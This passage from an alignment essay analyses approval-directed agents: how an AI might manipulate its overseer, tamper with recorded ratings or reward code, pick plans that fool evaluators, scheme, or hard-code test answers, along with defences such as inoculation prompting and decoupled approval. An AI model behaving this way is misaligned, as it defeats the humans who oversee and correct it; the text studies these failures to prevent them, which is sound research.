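The agent has to consult a learned stand-in for Hugh, which weakens this otherwise attractive parallel. The stand-in is sometimes wrong, and because it is part of the agent's own thinking, it also limits what the agent can do. Byrnes imagines an AI that, while inventing nanotechnology, considers exploring "metastable covalent plasma flux resonances". The present Hugh doesn't know what that means, so his stand-in can't evaluate the plan. A commenter suggested requiring the AI to explain new concepts until the simulated Hugh could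 rerun the experiments himself. That would be slow, and it depends on the explanations being honest.

Recorded approval has an advantage here because the real Hugh can wait until the machine exists and see whether it works, even if he would never have understood the plan. Developers who want results beyond their own understanding therefore have a practical reason to reward outcomes, but doing so brings back the agent's incentive to interfere with Hugh before he enters the score.

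Byrnes finds an example of Demski's solution in human pride. In his example, Alex admires Hugh, who prizes honesty. Alex would love Hugh's praise, but wouldn't want to get it by tricking Hugh into thinking that Alex is honest. The trick might impress the real Hugh later, but Alex imagines Hugh's reaction while deciding, and the imagined Hugh is appalled. Byrnes proposes that an innate reward in the human brain, which he calls "Approval Reward", produces this feeling.

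If Byrnes is right, an intelligent mind can care about somebody's approval without wanting to manipulate them. That is some evidence that the design is possible, though he doesn't claim to know how to build it. He grants that Alex may still deceive Hugh if other considerations outweigh the pride. A commenter worried that nothing corrects imagined approval when it diverges from what is good. Arthur might also search through millions of plans for the one that the imagined Hugh would rate highest, which Alex doesn't do, so pride in people may be a poor guide to what such a search would produce.

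### A prediction that can confirm itself

Christiano's claim that an Arthur trained on examples wouldn't manipulate Hugh is surprising, because that Arthur predicts whatever rating Hugh will enter later. A commenter on his essay objected that this Arthur looked very much like a one-step version of AIXI, an idealised agent that maximises predicted reward. If some argument would turn Hugh into a person with alien values who gave Arthur full marks, the commenter expected Arthur to show it to him.

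Christiano himself replied. He said that Arthur's decision affects the rating in two ways, because it changes which action Hugh is rating and may also change Hugh. AIXI takes both effects into account when it compares actions, whereas Arthur takes only the first into account. The following numbers illustrate his argument:

| | Rating for working | Rating for interfering |
|---|---|---|
| Unaltered Hugh | 0.80 | 0.05 |
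| Altered Hugh | 0 | 1 |

One-step AIXI predicts that if it works, Hugh will stay as he is and enter 0.80, and that if it interferes, the altered Hugh will enter 1, so it interferes. An agent that seeks intended approval considers only the top row, so it chooses to work.

Christiano's Arthur does something in between. It doesn't know which Hugh will enter the ratings, so it estimates the probability *p* that it will interfere. It then uses that same *p* to predict the rating for each action, as if its present choice had no bearing on the matter:

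- expected rating for working: 0.80(1 − *p*) + 0 × *p*
- expected rating for interfering: 0.05(1 − *p*) + 1 × *p*

Arthur does better by interfering when 1.75*p* > 0.75, or when *p* is above 3/7 (about 43 per cent). The formula in Christiano's comment swaps the two probabilities, but this calculation agrees with his conclusion that Arthur interferes only if it thinks interference is likely enough.

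Suppose Arthur starts out thinking there is a 20 per cent chance that it will interfere. Working has an expected rating of 0.64 and interfering has 0.24, so Arthur works. If it starts at 60 per cent, working has 0.32 and interfering has 0.62, so it interferes. Once Arthur can predict its own choice, it will become nearly certain of whichever action it began to favour and then take that action, so either prediction will turn out to be correct. If *p* is exactly 3/7, the expected ratings are equal, and the slightest change in *p* determines which action Arthur takes.

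Christiano accepted this. He wrote that it was hard to know what would happen, and that lower-level parts of the agent would have to resolve the ambiguity. If Arthur has a long record of honest work, it presumably starts with a low *p* and stays honest. But anyone who could convince Arthur that it was about to interfere would make it interfere, and Christiano thought that Arthur was now mainly vulnerable to outsiders.

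This Arthur can be tempted only by interference that changes the order in which Hugh ranks the options. In another of Christiano's examples, action X makes Hugh raise all his ratings by 0.2, but Hugh always rates action Y 0.1 higher than X. An agent that seeks recorded approval chooses X, because 0.2 is more than 0.1. Arthur chooses Y, because Y has the higher expected rating whatever Arthur believes about Hugh's condition. Arthur also has no reason to press the button that adds 1 to every rating, because work is worth 0.80 + *p* and pressing is worth 0.05 + *p*, so work is better whatever *p* is.

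An agent can therefore predict the recorded number very accurately without trying to force it up. Whether it tries depends on whether it treats the number as something its action will cause. That makes this design safer than one-step AIXI, but a designer who relies on it has to know both which number the agent predicts and what the agent believes about its own future behaviour.

Christiano didn't regard this as the main protection. He put more weight on keeping each action too small to contain a whole plan for seizing control, and on defining approval as the rating Hugh would give if the action didn't happen. That definition removes the bottom row of the table. Keeping actions small is harder to guarantee, as the commenter noted, because what counts as one step depends on the model Arthur has learned. In a single action, Arthur might immediately cut the connection to Hugh's terminal, then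 take as long as necessary to gain access and enter full marks. If Hugh rates whole plans instead, that danger returns, although Christiano thought it would be easier to handle because Hugh could watch the plan unfold.

### Plans that mislead Hugh before anyone carries them out

An Arthur that considers only how an unaltered Hugh would rate each action still searches for the one he would rate highest, and it can find one that he would rate highly by mistake. Suppose Arthur has a perfect simulation of Hugh. It shows the simulation a description of each possible plan, notes where the simulated Hugh sets an approval dial, and carries out the plan with the highest setting. Another commenter on Christiano's essay pointed out that this procedure will find a plan whose description brainwashes the simulated Hugh into approving, even though neither the real Hugh nor the record has been altered.

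The danger grows with the number of plans Arthur considers. Suppose one description in a million fools Hugh into giving a perfect score. If Arthur considers ten plans, it has a 1 in 100,000 chance of finding such a description. If it considers ten million, it will almost certainly find one and choose it over every honest plan. Arthur can therefore deceive Hugh without intending to, just by picking the highest-scoring plan from enough candidates.

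If Arthur wrote a description to mislead, it is reasonable to count it as interference with the evidence, so the rating it earns isn't intended approval. This is less clear if a neutral program described every plan in the same way and Arthur only picked the one rated highest. In that case Hugh has made a mistake, and his mistaken rating is his intended approval.

Christiano responded by applying approval to Arthur's reasoning as well as its actions. Arthur would perform a calculation because Hugh would rate that calculation highly, not because it helps to find a high score. Hugh wouldn't approve of a step such as "look for wording that Hugh will misread", so Arthur wouldn't take it. Christiano wrote that actions exploiting errors in Hugh's ratings "don't lead to approval for approved reasons".

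This seems to require Hugh to approve of the reasoning about his approval, and so on without end. Christiano replied that the process stops at steps too small for approval to make sense. A program moves data from one register to another because that is its next instruction, and the same is true inside a goal-directed agent. One critic argued that each level of oversight would solve the problem for the level above but face the same problem itself. Christiano answered that this causes trouble only if something goal-directed operates below the lowest level Hugh oversees, because simple rules would not search for his mistakes.

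That answer deals well with deliberate deception, but less completely with the search through ten million plans. Each step of the search looks innocent, because the agent only thinks of a plan, predicts what Hugh would say, and keeps the best one so far. Hugh would have to understand why such a broad search was dangerous and object to its breadth. Considering only two or three plans doesn't settle the matter either, because the process that generates them might already favour plans that fool him.

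Another reply in the comments was that Hugh should be smarter than whatever generates the options. In later work, Christiano tries to arrange this by giving Hugh AI helpers. His largest concern, however, was whether approval of small steps would produce an agent whose overall behaviour Hugh would approve of. He suspected that this approach might be more brittle than building a goal-directed agent out of goal-directed parts.

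Training makes internal approval harder to arrange, because a developer usually can't inspect each step of a neural network's reasoning. In the original essay, Christiano thought that a search that judged candidate agents only by their outward behaviour probably couldn't produce approval-directed agents. He later withdrew that conclusion in a note, and made it a priority either to handle this case or to identify the exact obstacle.

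### Turner and Shah on agents that optimise an evaluation

Alex Turner, an alignment researcher, argued in 2022 against the whole pattern, in which an *actor* proposes plans, a grader evaluates them, and training aims to make the actor want high evaluations. Suppose the grader estimates how many diamonds a plan will produce. Even if training works perfectly, the agent will want high estimates and have no interest in diamonds for their own sake, so it will willingly choose a plan that fools the grader. Turner called such agents *grader-optimisers*, and he counted approval-directed agents among them.

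Turner preferred an agent that values diamonds directly. It would still evaluate plans, but only as a way to get diamonds. A plan to trick its own evaluation would lead to fewer diamonds, so the agent would want to avoid it. Turner compared this to a child who works hard because he values hard work. The child makes plans to work hard, but not in order to rate his own plans highly.

Rohin Shah, another safety researcher, disputed that this made direct values the better choice. Developers have to instil the values, and they can get them slightly wrong. Shah described an "almost-value-child" who values challenging things that require hard work, and so takes harder and harder courses and gets worse and worse grades. An agent with slightly wrong values will search for outcomes that score well by its values and badly by ours, just as a grader-optimiser searches for plans that score well with a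 faulty grader. Shah asked for a story in which a grader-optimiser causes a disaster, with no parallel story for an agent with direct values.

Someone on Turner's side of the discussion replied that the grader-optimiser wants to manipulate its grader even when everything goes according to plan. Shah answered that if everything goes according to plan, the grader is perfect and the agent can't manipulate it. Turner's ally took "according to plan" to mean only that the agent cared about the chosen evaluation, whether or not anyone could exploit it. Shah also required the evaluation to be sound.

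Turner and Shah disagreed about which agents were grader-optimisers. Turner had sketched a program for an agent that values diamonds. It proposes changes to a plan, predicts the consequences, and keeps the changes that lead to more diamonds. Shah thought this looked like an ordinary grader-optimiser, since it keeps whatever gets a higher score. Turner replied that the score in his program is a prediction of how many diamonds there will be, whereas a grader-optimiser predicts what the diamond grader will output. Shah pointed out that the agent needs a model to make either prediction, and that a plan might fool either model. On his view, the grader-optimiser is worse only if the grader is especially bad at detecting plans that will trick it.

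Turner then argued that the two agents would think of different plans. Training that rewards high grader output teaches an agent about the grader, so it readily thinks of ideas like "study the grader's code". The other agent, trained for diamonds, learns about diamonds and gets no practice in looking for plans that fool its own evaluation, although it might stumble on one. Shah agreed that the agents would differ, but said Turner could show that one was safer only by explaining what training each had received and how developers would arrange it. Turner admitted that he was still somewhat confused about exactly where to draw the distinction.

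At one point Turner summarised how difficult he thought each of them considered the options:

| Task | Turner's view | Shah's view, as Turner guessed it |
|---|---|---|
| Train an agent to want high evaluations | Very, very hard | Hard |
| Get good results from that agent | Extremely hard | Very hard |
| Train an agent to have chosen values | Moderate to hard | Hard |
| Get good results from that agent | Hard | Hard |

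Shah also saw an advantage in evaluations. Developers who instil values must decide in advance what to reward, such as diamonds rather than sapphires. An evaluator who doesn't yet know which is better can say so, and give the highest score to a plan that helps him find out. This flexibility is much of the appeal of approval-directed agents.

Turner's objection is strongest against an agent that seeks recorded approval. Such an agent can gain by altering Hugh, hiding evidence or changing the score, as well as from any mistake Hugh would make by himself. An agent that seeks intended approval can gain only from those mistakes. Hugh can make them rarer by taking more time, getting better help and letting Arthur propose fewer and smaller steps. These measures don't remove the first agent's incentive to interfere, because judging carefully doesn't help if Arthur can replace the number Hugh enters.

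## Judging which concept training will produce

Hugh's ratings of honest work and idling fit intended approval and recorded approval equally well, so a developer can't use them to determine which of the two Arthur has learned. A successful press of the button is always evidence for recorded approval.

### What a successful press does to the odds

Suppose a developer starts out thinking that intended approval is 1,000 times as likely as recorded approval. Then Arthur presses the button during training, and 1.05 goes into the record, as recorded approval predicts. Intended approval predicts 0.05, so it fits only if the 1.05 is a mistake. If a press would get such a score by mistake one time in 100, the score is 100 times as likely under recorded approval, and the odds in favor of intended approval drop to 10 to 1. After a second successful press, they drop to 1 to 10.

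Catching Arthur doesn't reverse this. If Hugh notices a press and enters 0.05, both concepts predict that number, intended approval because Hugh disapproves and recorded approval because that is what went into the record. Every training label is a recorded score, so recorded approval fits all of them, while intended approval fits only the labels that nobody has interfered with. As long as Hugh rates only what Arthur has actually done, no entry can count against recorded approval. Some feedback schemes have Hugh rate other actions too, which changes how likely training is to produce each concept. If Arthur expected a press to go unnoticed and Hugh caught it, Arthur will revise its estimate of how closely Hugh is watching, and can go on seeking recorded approval.

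The fall to 1 in 10 depends on treating the two mistakes as unrelated. Arthur might notice that the wrong entries appear only after a press, and conclude that each label is Hugh's opinion plus whatever the button adds. That theory also predicts every label, and Arthur could believe it while still caring only about Hugh's opinion. But reinforcement learning changes what Arthur does as well as what it predicts. Pressing earned 1.05, compared with 0.80 for honest work, so the training algorithm makes pressing more likely next time, whatever Arthur believes about the label.

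### Which concept is simpler

If Arthur never interferes during training, the developer has only the starting odds to judge by. A common way to set these odds is to halve a hypothesis's probability for each extra bit of information needed to write it down, which favours simple hypotheses. Intended approval may not be shorter than recorded approval, but if it were 20 bits shorter, it would start out about a million times as likely, and three successful presses would cancel that advantage.

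Stuart Armstrong, an AI safety researcher, raised this problem in *Nearest unblocked strategy versus learning patches* (2017). He imagined a cleaning robot that breaks a white vase. Its designers forbid it to break white vases, so it breaks a blue one, and they forbid that too. Armstrong hoped that a robot could learn what the prohibitions have in common. It might infer from enough prohibitions about vases, cats and paintings that it shouldn't imprison small children. But he wondered whether it would just learn to manipulate the person who issues the prohibitions.

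One commenter was hopeful, because neural networks tend to learn simple functions first, and a ban on breaking vases is simpler than a list of colours. Another replied that this helps only when the unwanted rule is more complicated than the intended one. If people reward an AI by pressing a button, the simplest theory that fits its rewards will often be that they come from the button being pressed. Armstrong accepted this and added that he no longer really agreed with his old post.

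In a separate discussion of the same post, one participant expected an AI to learn by default that "things are legitimate iff a human would label them as legitimate". Getting it to learn anything else would take some further ingredient. Armstrong suggested a *familiarity score* for each situation, based on how fully and quickly people understand what is going on:

- **High familiarity.** The AI takes people's ratings as accurate. This might be Hugh reading a short letter in his own language.
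- **Medium familiarity.** People sometimes decide, after careful thought, that a rating was wrong. This might be Hugh reviewing a long computer program.
- **Low familiarity.** The AI assumes that some ratings are wrong in ways that even careful thought wouldn't reveal. It has to work out which ones by extending what it learned from the medium cases.

Armstrong thought this shouldn't lead the AI to learn only human approval, because the scheme assumes that approval is sometimes wrong. The other participant objected that the AI would still need good starting assumptions about which judgements are correct, or it would go wrong in cases where nobody could give feedback even in principle. It also wasn't clear what "correct" meant, since you can't put somebody in a box to think for 500 years.

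Another difficulty is that Hugh's second rating goes into the record, just as his first did. An AI that sought "whatever rating Hugh finally settles on" would fit all the medium cases, and it could get a good final rating by wearing him down.

Armstrong replied that people know something about what failures look like, such as answers that seem seductive, and should be able to use that knowledge. The discussion also produced a more concrete proposal. If designers can find actions that fool their scoring program about as well as the AI can, they can label those actions −1 and train on them together with the scores for ordinary actions. The proposal didn't quite work as stated, but such labels would be evidence for intended approval, because the designers would be scoring a trick that no one had carried out.

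Language models have a different starting point, because they are trained on a great deal of text before anyone rates them. Much of that text is about what other people want, so a model already has a good concept of doing what Hugh would want. Alex Mallen and Buck Shlegeris of Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, make a version of this argument in *The behavioral selection model for predicting AI motivations* (2025). Developers can make the motives they intend very salient to a model, for instance in a written specification, and the model's tendency to imitate people may help.

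The same reading also teaches a model about reward functions, graders and fictional machines that will do anything for a high score. The model can easily represent both concepts by the time training on ratings begins, so its familiarity with human wishes favors intended approval less than it might seem to.

### Turner's argument that reward is not the aim

The argument so far depends on the assumption that an agent trained on rewards forms a theory of where they come from and pursues that source. Alex Turner, who also criticised approval-directed agents, rejected this assumption in his 2022 essay *Reward is not the optimization target*. He pointed out that reward strengthens whatever thoughts and decisions led to it, and that these usually aren't about reward. Suppose you go out for pizza with friends and enjoy it. Your brain becomes more likely to repeat thoughts such as "the pizza shop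 is nearby". You become more interested in reward itself only if you were thinking about how rewarding the pizza would be.

An AI that earns reward for putting rubbish in a bin has been attending to rubbish. If it later learns that a button triggers the reward, it has no obvious reason to press the button. Turner suggested calling reward a "cognition-updater", because the word "reward" makes it sound like something the AI must want. When people asked why an AI wouldn't start thinking about reward early in training, he replied that one could equally ask why an AI that puts rubbish away in a blue room doesn't start caring about blue walls.

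Turner's claim is about what he calls a *reward optimiser*, an agent that reliably prefers getting reward without completing the task to completing the task without getting reward. Such an agent is close to one that seeks recorded approval.

Turner answered the natural objection that training selects for agents that get high reward by arguing that it selects just as strongly for anything that always accompanies reward. For example, if an agent gets reward exactly when it reaches a goal, and the goal is the only red object around, training equally favours agents that seek reward, goals or red objects. He added that evolution selected humans for passing on their genes, yet it didn't produce people whose overriding aim is to do so.

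This argument works only while reward and the task go together, and they stop doing so once Arthur has pressed the button successfully. Turner advised keeping the button away from the AI until it understands what pressing would do. By then it should care about putting rubbish away, and it will see that pressing the button would turn it into an agent that no longer did so. It would therefore leave the button alone. But it might also avoid correction, like the grid agent that walked around the user.

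Some theorems show that a learning algorithm will end up with whichever behaviour earns the most reward. Turner argued that the conditions of these theorems don't hold in the real world, because the agent would have to explore far too much. Cocaine may be very rewarding, but most people never try it, so their brains never learn to seek it. An AI that tried every possible action at least once would quickly destroy itself.

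*Found by Search, Broken by a Shortcut* (2026) describes earlier work in which the same researchers trained small agents with PPO, a standard reinforcement learning algorithm that Turner's argument covers. The agents had simulated needs and earned reward for satisfying them. From the start, they could either solve a task or press a button, an easy action that simply reset the needs. They learned to press the button and stopped solving the task.

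The researchers then ran an automated search over 12 parameters of the reward to find a version that trained agents better. Agents had no free reset during the search, so it did not test whether a reward would still work when that shortcut was available. When the researchers added a free reset and retrained agents with the selected reward, learning collapsed, and those agents did worse than agents trained on the task alone.

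In one respect, the earlier result supports Turner. Solving the task would have maximised even the agents' own reward, so they weren't maximising reward when they pressed the reset. Training had strengthened an easy habit. This gives an overseer little reassurance, because an agent can do just as much harm by pressing the reset out of habit as by pressing it to get a high score.

Others disputed the scope of Turner's argument. *when is reward ever the optimization target* notes that the writer Gwern argued that reward is the target for a broad range of reinforcement learning algorithms. The clearest example is an agent that chooses by searching for plans with high predicted reward, because its designers have made reward its aim. In 2023 Turner added a note limiting the essay to methods that adjust a policy directly, without such planning.

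Another part of the argument is weaker for language models. In 2022 Turner expected an agent to learn about reward only after it had come to care about other things. But a language model has already learned about reward when reinforcement learning begins. It might reason about what the grader is looking for in its first exercise, and a good score would strengthen that habit. Turner has since accepted this and considers reward optimisers more likely than he did, though he still predicts that ordinary training won't produce one spontaneously.

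He also stresses that nearly all the reward hacking seen so far has been unintended solutions, such as code with the expected test answers written into it, and that models very rarely tamper with the reward itself. This distinction matters for his claim about motives, but both are disagreement cases for Hugh, since code that only looks correct also gets a higher score than Hugh would give it if he knew how it worked.

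### Following a motive through training

Turner and his critics agree that training strengthens whatever leads to reward. In *The behavioral selection model for predicting AI motivations*, Mallen and Shlegeris use this idea to predict an AI's motives. They define a *cognitive pattern* as any computation inside an AI that influences its actions, and a *motivation* as a pattern that favours actions predicted to lead to some result. A motivation is *fit* to the extent that the behaviour it causes gets it selected, so that it still influences the AI after deployment.

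To apply the model, you draw a diagram of what causes what, from the AI's actions to the reward and then to influence over the finished AI. You place a possible motivation in the diagram and ask what a capable AI with that motivation would do. Then you follow the arrows to see how far those actions would strengthen the motivation. Finally, you allow for how likely the motivation was to arise at all.

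The post's example is a coding agent whose reward is the number of tests it passes plus a score from a reward model. Suppose that of 100 tests, 95 are correct and 5 have errors that let only wrong code pass. An agent that seeks intended approval passes 95 tests, while one that seeks recorded approval passes all 100, so training strengthens the second agent's motivation more. This pressure against intended approval comes entirely from the 5 faulty tests, and it would disappear if the developers fixed them and the reward model had no flaws.

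Recorded approval isn't always fit, either. Suppose an agent wants a high number in the log files, and it edits the logs after the training algorithm has read the reward. The agent gets its high number, but training doesn't strengthen its motivation. If it can't edit the logs, it has to pass tests, which raises both the logged number and the real reward. How fit the motivation is therefore depends on what the agent can access.

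If the scoring is flawed, several kinds of motivation can be fitter than intended approval:

- **Fitness-seeking.** The AI wants reward, or something closely tied to its own selection, for its own sake.
- **Scheming.** The AI wants something that depends on its being selected, such as long-term power, and earns reward in order to get it.
- **A mixture of narrower motives.** The AI might care about passing tests when it writes code and about pleasing the user when it chats, and between them these motives could earn the maximum reward.

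Since all of these can earn full reward, fitness alone doesn't determine which one will emerge. Simplicity may favour fitness-seeking and scheming, because one general motive covers every training task. The number of possible goals favours scheming, because a great many long-term goals would lead an AI to seek reward for now. Speed favours fitness-seeking over scheming, because a schemer has to work out each time why reward serves its goal, and it might favour a mixture of habits even more.

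Training could still produce the intended concept of approval. Mallen and Shlegeris compare their model to Bayesian inference and advise basing predictions on the final probabilities rather than on which motive training strengthened most. Training rarely makes an AI's behaviour optimal. Many current models probably never try certain kinds of reward hacking during training, and training can't strengthen something a model never does. An AI might also keep the intended motive and acquire a few narrow bad habits that earn the remaining reward.

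They mention another possibility in a footnote. Suppose an AI that wants to do what its developers want gets a low score because it won't write the expected answers into its code. Training might change its beliefs instead of its motives, so that it comes to think the developers want hard-coded answers. This AI still seeks intended approval but is wrong about what the developers intend. If they convinced it that they didn't want hard-coded answers, it would stop writing them, whereas a reward-seeker would still care about what the grader rewards.

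In approval-directed training, Christiano wanted Hugh to judge each step, partly so that Arthur would have less reason to pursue outcomes. Mallen and Shlegeris agree that such feedback weakens the link between outcomes and selection, but they point out that it does not make schemers less fit. An agent with a secret long-term goal can earn approval for its steps just as it can earn reward for results.

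They also acknowledge that an AI's final motives may depend on the order of events in training, which the diagram leaves out. For example, if developers catch an AI using a crude hack early on and penalise it, the AI may never try a subtler version that would have worked.

### Many ways to want a good score

Mallen develops the first of these possibilities in Redwood Research's *Fitness-Seekers* (2026). He argues that anyone who finds reward-seeking plausible should take some similar motives just as seriously. The classic reward-seeker wants high reward for the current *episode*, meaning the set of actions that share a reward. Another agent might care only about how strongly training will reinforce its current action. Training reinforces an action according to its *return*, which is the sum of the rewards that follow:

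G*ₜ* = r*ₜ* + γr*ₜ₊₁* + γ²r*ₜ₊₂* + …

Here r*ₜ* is the reward at step *t*, and γ is a discount that usually makes later rewards count for less. If the only reward comes at the end of the episode, as is common for language models, Mallen treats these two agents as behaving identically. They can behave differently if each step also gets its own approval score, as in MONA. A third kind of agent, the *influence-seeker*, wants to remain part of the AI that people use, and will give up reward now if that helps it do so.

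Developers could tell some of these agents apart with an *honest test*, in which they truthfully offer the AI a high reward for doing something harmful or unproductive. A reward-seeker should accept, even if it knows that the developers will then try to train the tendency out of it. An influence-seeker should refuse so that it stays in use. An agent that seeks intended approval should also refuse, so the test can't distinguish between those two.

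Mallen warns that training against such tests can make matters worse, because the reward-seeker may stop believing the offers, or training may replace it with an influence-seeker that is harder to notice. Developers racing to release a model may feel pressure to take that risk.

By May 2026, Mallen thought that current AIs' misbehaviour increasingly resembled fitness-seeking. Redwood Research's *Risk from fitness-seeking AIs* lists AIs hard-coding answers to test cases, training on test data and playing down problems with their work. He described this behaviour as "still somewhat incoherent", and thinks much of the risk comes from AIs that are only partly fitness-seeking and otherwise benign.

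These examples show that models do things that score well, but it is harder to establish why. *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates* (2026) defines reward-seeking as the degree to which a model represents its grader and acts on what it believes the grader rewards. A model can consistently earn high reward without doing this. It can also seek reward in some settings and not in others. For instance, it might reason about graders in tasks that resemble its training exercises but rely on a sense of what pleases users in ordinary chat. According to Mallen and Shlegeris, Anthropic researchers found a model that cared about reward hacking when it was coding but behaved well in chat. The question of which concept a model has learned may therefore have no single answer.

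### When a general motive beats local habits

If habits can earn reward without any thought of the grader, it isn't obvious why reward-seeking should develop at all. A toy model from March 2026 offers an explanation. It divides an AI's attempts at an exercise into those where it reasons about reward and those where it relies on *local skill*, meaning habits that work in that exercise. Let *p* be the probability that it reasons about reward, and let R and L be the average rewards from the two kinds of attempt. The expected reward is

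*p*R + (1 − *p*)L

Training increases *p* if R is greater than L, but it also improves local skill, which can close the gap between R and L. Training changes *p* at a rate proportional to *p*(1 − *p*)(R − L), so a way of thinking that the AI rarely tries will spread slowly even if it works well.

For example, suppose an AI reasons about reward in 1 per cent of attempts (*p* = 0.01), and those attempts earn 0.6 on average, while local skill earns 0.4 (L = 0.4). The push on *p* is 0.01 × 0.99 × 0.2, or about 0.002. If everything is equally easy to learn, the push on local skill is (1 − *p*)L(1 − L), or about 0.24. This second push is about 120 times as strong, so local skill will probably catch up before reward-seeking has spread.

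Suppose the AI trains on 1,000 different exercises. Habits from one are useless in the others, but reasoning about reward helps in all of them, so the pushes on *p* add up to about 2, eight times the push on local skill in any one exercise. Reward-seeking can then become dominant. In simulations, the rarer reward-seeking is at the start, the more varied the exercises have to be for this to happen.

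The model depends on strong assumptions that nobody has checked against real training. One is that better habits don't help an AI that is reasoning about reward. Another is that each attempt is one of two types, when an AI might well do a bit of both. Developers could, however, try to measure some parts of the model, such as how well each way of thinking carries over from one exercise to another. Researchers have already seen reasoning about reward emerge in real training runs.

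The model also doesn't determine whether a reward-seeker would interfere. An AI that tries to do what a good grader would reward counts as a reward-seeker, and it might behave very well. A reward-seeker becomes dangerous to Hugh if it instead looks for ways to raise the score and counts fooling or replacing him among them.

### From small cheats to rewriting the reward

In 2024, Carson Denison and colleagues at Anthropic tested whether small cheats lead to large ones. They trained a Claude model on a series of exercises that it could game in increasingly serious ways, starting with flattery. Then they put it in a setting where it could edit the code that computed its own reward, which none of the exercises had taught it to do. It did so, but in well under 1 per cent of roughly 33,000 trials.

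Turner takes the rarity as support for his view, since the model nearly always left an obviously accessible reward alone. But the experiment also shows that a model can sometimes tamper with its reward without direct practice, and rare events matter more in training than in a test. If a model tampers in one attempt out of 10,000, a million training attempts will include about 100 cases, and each success makes the next more likely. The result doesn't show which concept the model had learned, because it might have left the reward alone out of respect for the researchers' wishes or because it seldom thought of changing it.

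### Asking for the cheat during training

Developers can't always stop a model from cheating in training, but they may be able to change what it learns from cheating. *Inoculation prompting* does this by adding an instruction during training that asks for the unwanted behaviour, and removing the instruction afterwards. Mallen and Shlegeris describe it as changing what developers ask for to match what training rewards.

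Hugh could use this method by telling Arthur, "In this exercise, please press the button." Hugh now wants Arthur to press it, so his own rating might be 0.95, close to the recorded score of about 1. Because both concepts now predict a high score, a successful press barely changes the odds between them, whereas without the instruction each press multiplied the odds of recorded approval over intended approval by 100. Arthur can therefore get better at pressing the button without learning to ignore Hugh's wishes.

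*Inoculation Prompting* (2025) tested the method on Qwen 2 7B, a small open language model. The researchers trained it on programming answers that passed the test shown in the question but failed other tests. When they added an instruction asking for such answers during training, the finished model cheated less and produced more correct solutions than a model trained without the instruction. This is probably because it could still learn useful things from the bad examples, such as correct syntax and how to follow instructions.

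In *Countdown-Code* (2026), models had to solve arithmetic puzzles by writing an expression in one file, but they could also tamper with another file that checked the answer. When an instruction described this loophole, two Qwen models exploited it nearly 100 per cent of the time in training. The cheating almost disappeared after the researchers removed the instruction.

The models may have learned only that certain words in the prompt go with cheating, not that they should respect their developers' wishes. *Neologism Inoculation Prompting* (2026) cites Riché and Warncke, who attribute part of the benefit to training with a fixed prompt, whatever it says. But the prompt's meaning also seems to matter. In the Qwen 2 7B experiment, four instructions unrelated to cheating worked much worse.

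The remaining association can cause trouble later. *Neologism Inoculation Prompting* also describes research in which sentences that resembled the training instruction triggered bad behaviour even when they meant the opposite. A developer who wrote "do not exploit the tests" might get the behaviour the sentence forbids. Researchers have tried mixing in clean examples, and tying the behaviour to a password that developers can block once people are using the model. *Neologism Inoculation Prompting* trains a new word to stand for the unwanted behaviour, then uses that word as the label.

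A related method uses bad ratings without asking for bad behaviour. *Evaluation-Conditioned Training* (2026) labels feedback according to how it was evaluated, so that a model can learn how weak oversight differs from strong oversight and apply the difference where strong oversight isn't available. Armstrong's familiarity score similarly relied on learning how ratings go wrong. So far, the evidence for the newer method comes from two deliberately small experiments that tested whether the labels could change a model's behaviour at all.

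Inoculation prompting is no longer limited to small models. According to *Neologism Inoculation Prompting*, researchers applied it to reward hacking in production reinforcement learning in 2025, and Anthropic has reported using it to train Claude Opus 4.6 and Claude Mythos Preview. But Wong and colleagues found in 2026 that it gives only partial protection against reward hacking in reinforcement learning. This may be because a model keeps trying new things as it trains. An instruction to press the button doesn't permit Arthur to delete Hugh's files. If Arthur discovers that deleting them also raises its score, that success still counts in favour of recorded approval.

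## Collecting ratings so that interference does not pay

Ordinary training strengthens Arthur's habit of pressing the button because Hugh's rating of the press enters the record after the press has taken effect. Developers who can't make the record tamper-proof can still change when Hugh rates an action, which actions he rates, and how much he knows about the results.

### Rating a proposal before Arthur carries it out

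The simplest change is to collect the rating before the agent acts. In a scheme that Uesato and colleagues call *human-in-the-loop approval*, Arthur describes each action it proposes, and Hugh scores the description before Arthur acts. If Arthur proposes pressing the button, Hugh enters 0.05, and training uses that number even if Arthur then presses it. Hugh could also veto proposals that score too low, but the scheme works without a veto.

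One press can still inflate later ratings. If the button stays down and adds 1 to every rating Hugh enters afterwards, a proposal to work gets 1.80 and a proposal to press again gets 1.05. Working is still ahead by 0.75, so Arthur learns to prefer it as long as training judges each proposal by its own rating. This kind of training is called *myopic*. Hugh has to include an action's long-term effects in his rating because the algorithm doesn't account for them.

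Uesato and colleagues consider the scheme impractical, since Arthur has to wait for Hugh at every step. An agent that took one action a second would need 28,800 ratings in an eight-hour day.

### Scoring only the actions under review

Christiano's *Concrete approval-directed agents* needs far fewer ratings. It uses two learners, A and B. A proposes each action, and 99 times out of 100 the system carries it out without scoring A. The remaining time, B may challenge the proposal. If B doesn't, the system carries it out and B gets 0. If B does, a human operator studies the proposal and gives each learner a score of 1 or −1, A for the quality of the proposal and B for whether the challenge was appropriate. The system then drops the proposal and asks A for a new one.

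B gains from a challenge only if it expects the operator to agree more than half the time, so most of the operator's effort should go to doubtful cases. Out of 100,000 actions, about 1,000 would reach B. If B challenged one in ten of those, the operator would score 100.

Training teaches A to propose whatever would score highest given that the operator reviews it. This removes the reward for pressing the button. When the operator scores a proposal to press the button, nobody presses it, and when the system does press it, A gets no score that the button could raise. A also can't propose pressing the button only when the proposal will go unreviewed, because the system doesn't decide whether to review a proposal until A has made it.

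The operator can call on more approval-directed agents to look for faults in a proposal, and B gets a chance to challenge every action those helpers take. Christiano considered this help critical. His plan rested on three hopes:

- AI systems can explain their choices nearly as well as they can make them.
- A person with AI helpers can judge those explanations as if the person were as smart as the helpers.
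- No system can learn to undermine the evaluation, for example with a proposal that damages the judgement of anyone who reads it.

The last hope is the most relevant to interference, because A still has a reason to write misleading proposals. Christiano expected developers to discover some attacks by running the procedure and then block them, but for some problems even a few failures would be too many. In an earlier version, a slightly less intelligent system filtered everything A and B wrote before the operator saw it. He dropped the filter after realising that A and B might implicitly communicate with it, so its limited intelligence guaranteed nothing. He added that this "may serve as a bad omen of surprises to come".

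### Rating one action while carrying out another

*Decoupled approval*, the method that Uesato and colleagues propose, lets Arthur keep working while Hugh rates at his own pace. Arthur carries out one action and asks about another, which it picks independently. In state *s*, a single round of training goes as follows:

1. Arthur draws an action *a* from its policy π and carries it out.
2. It independently draws a query *k* from the same policy.
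3. The world moves to state *s′*, and Arthur receives a rating of the query, *d* = c(*s′*, *k*, δ(*s*, *k*)).
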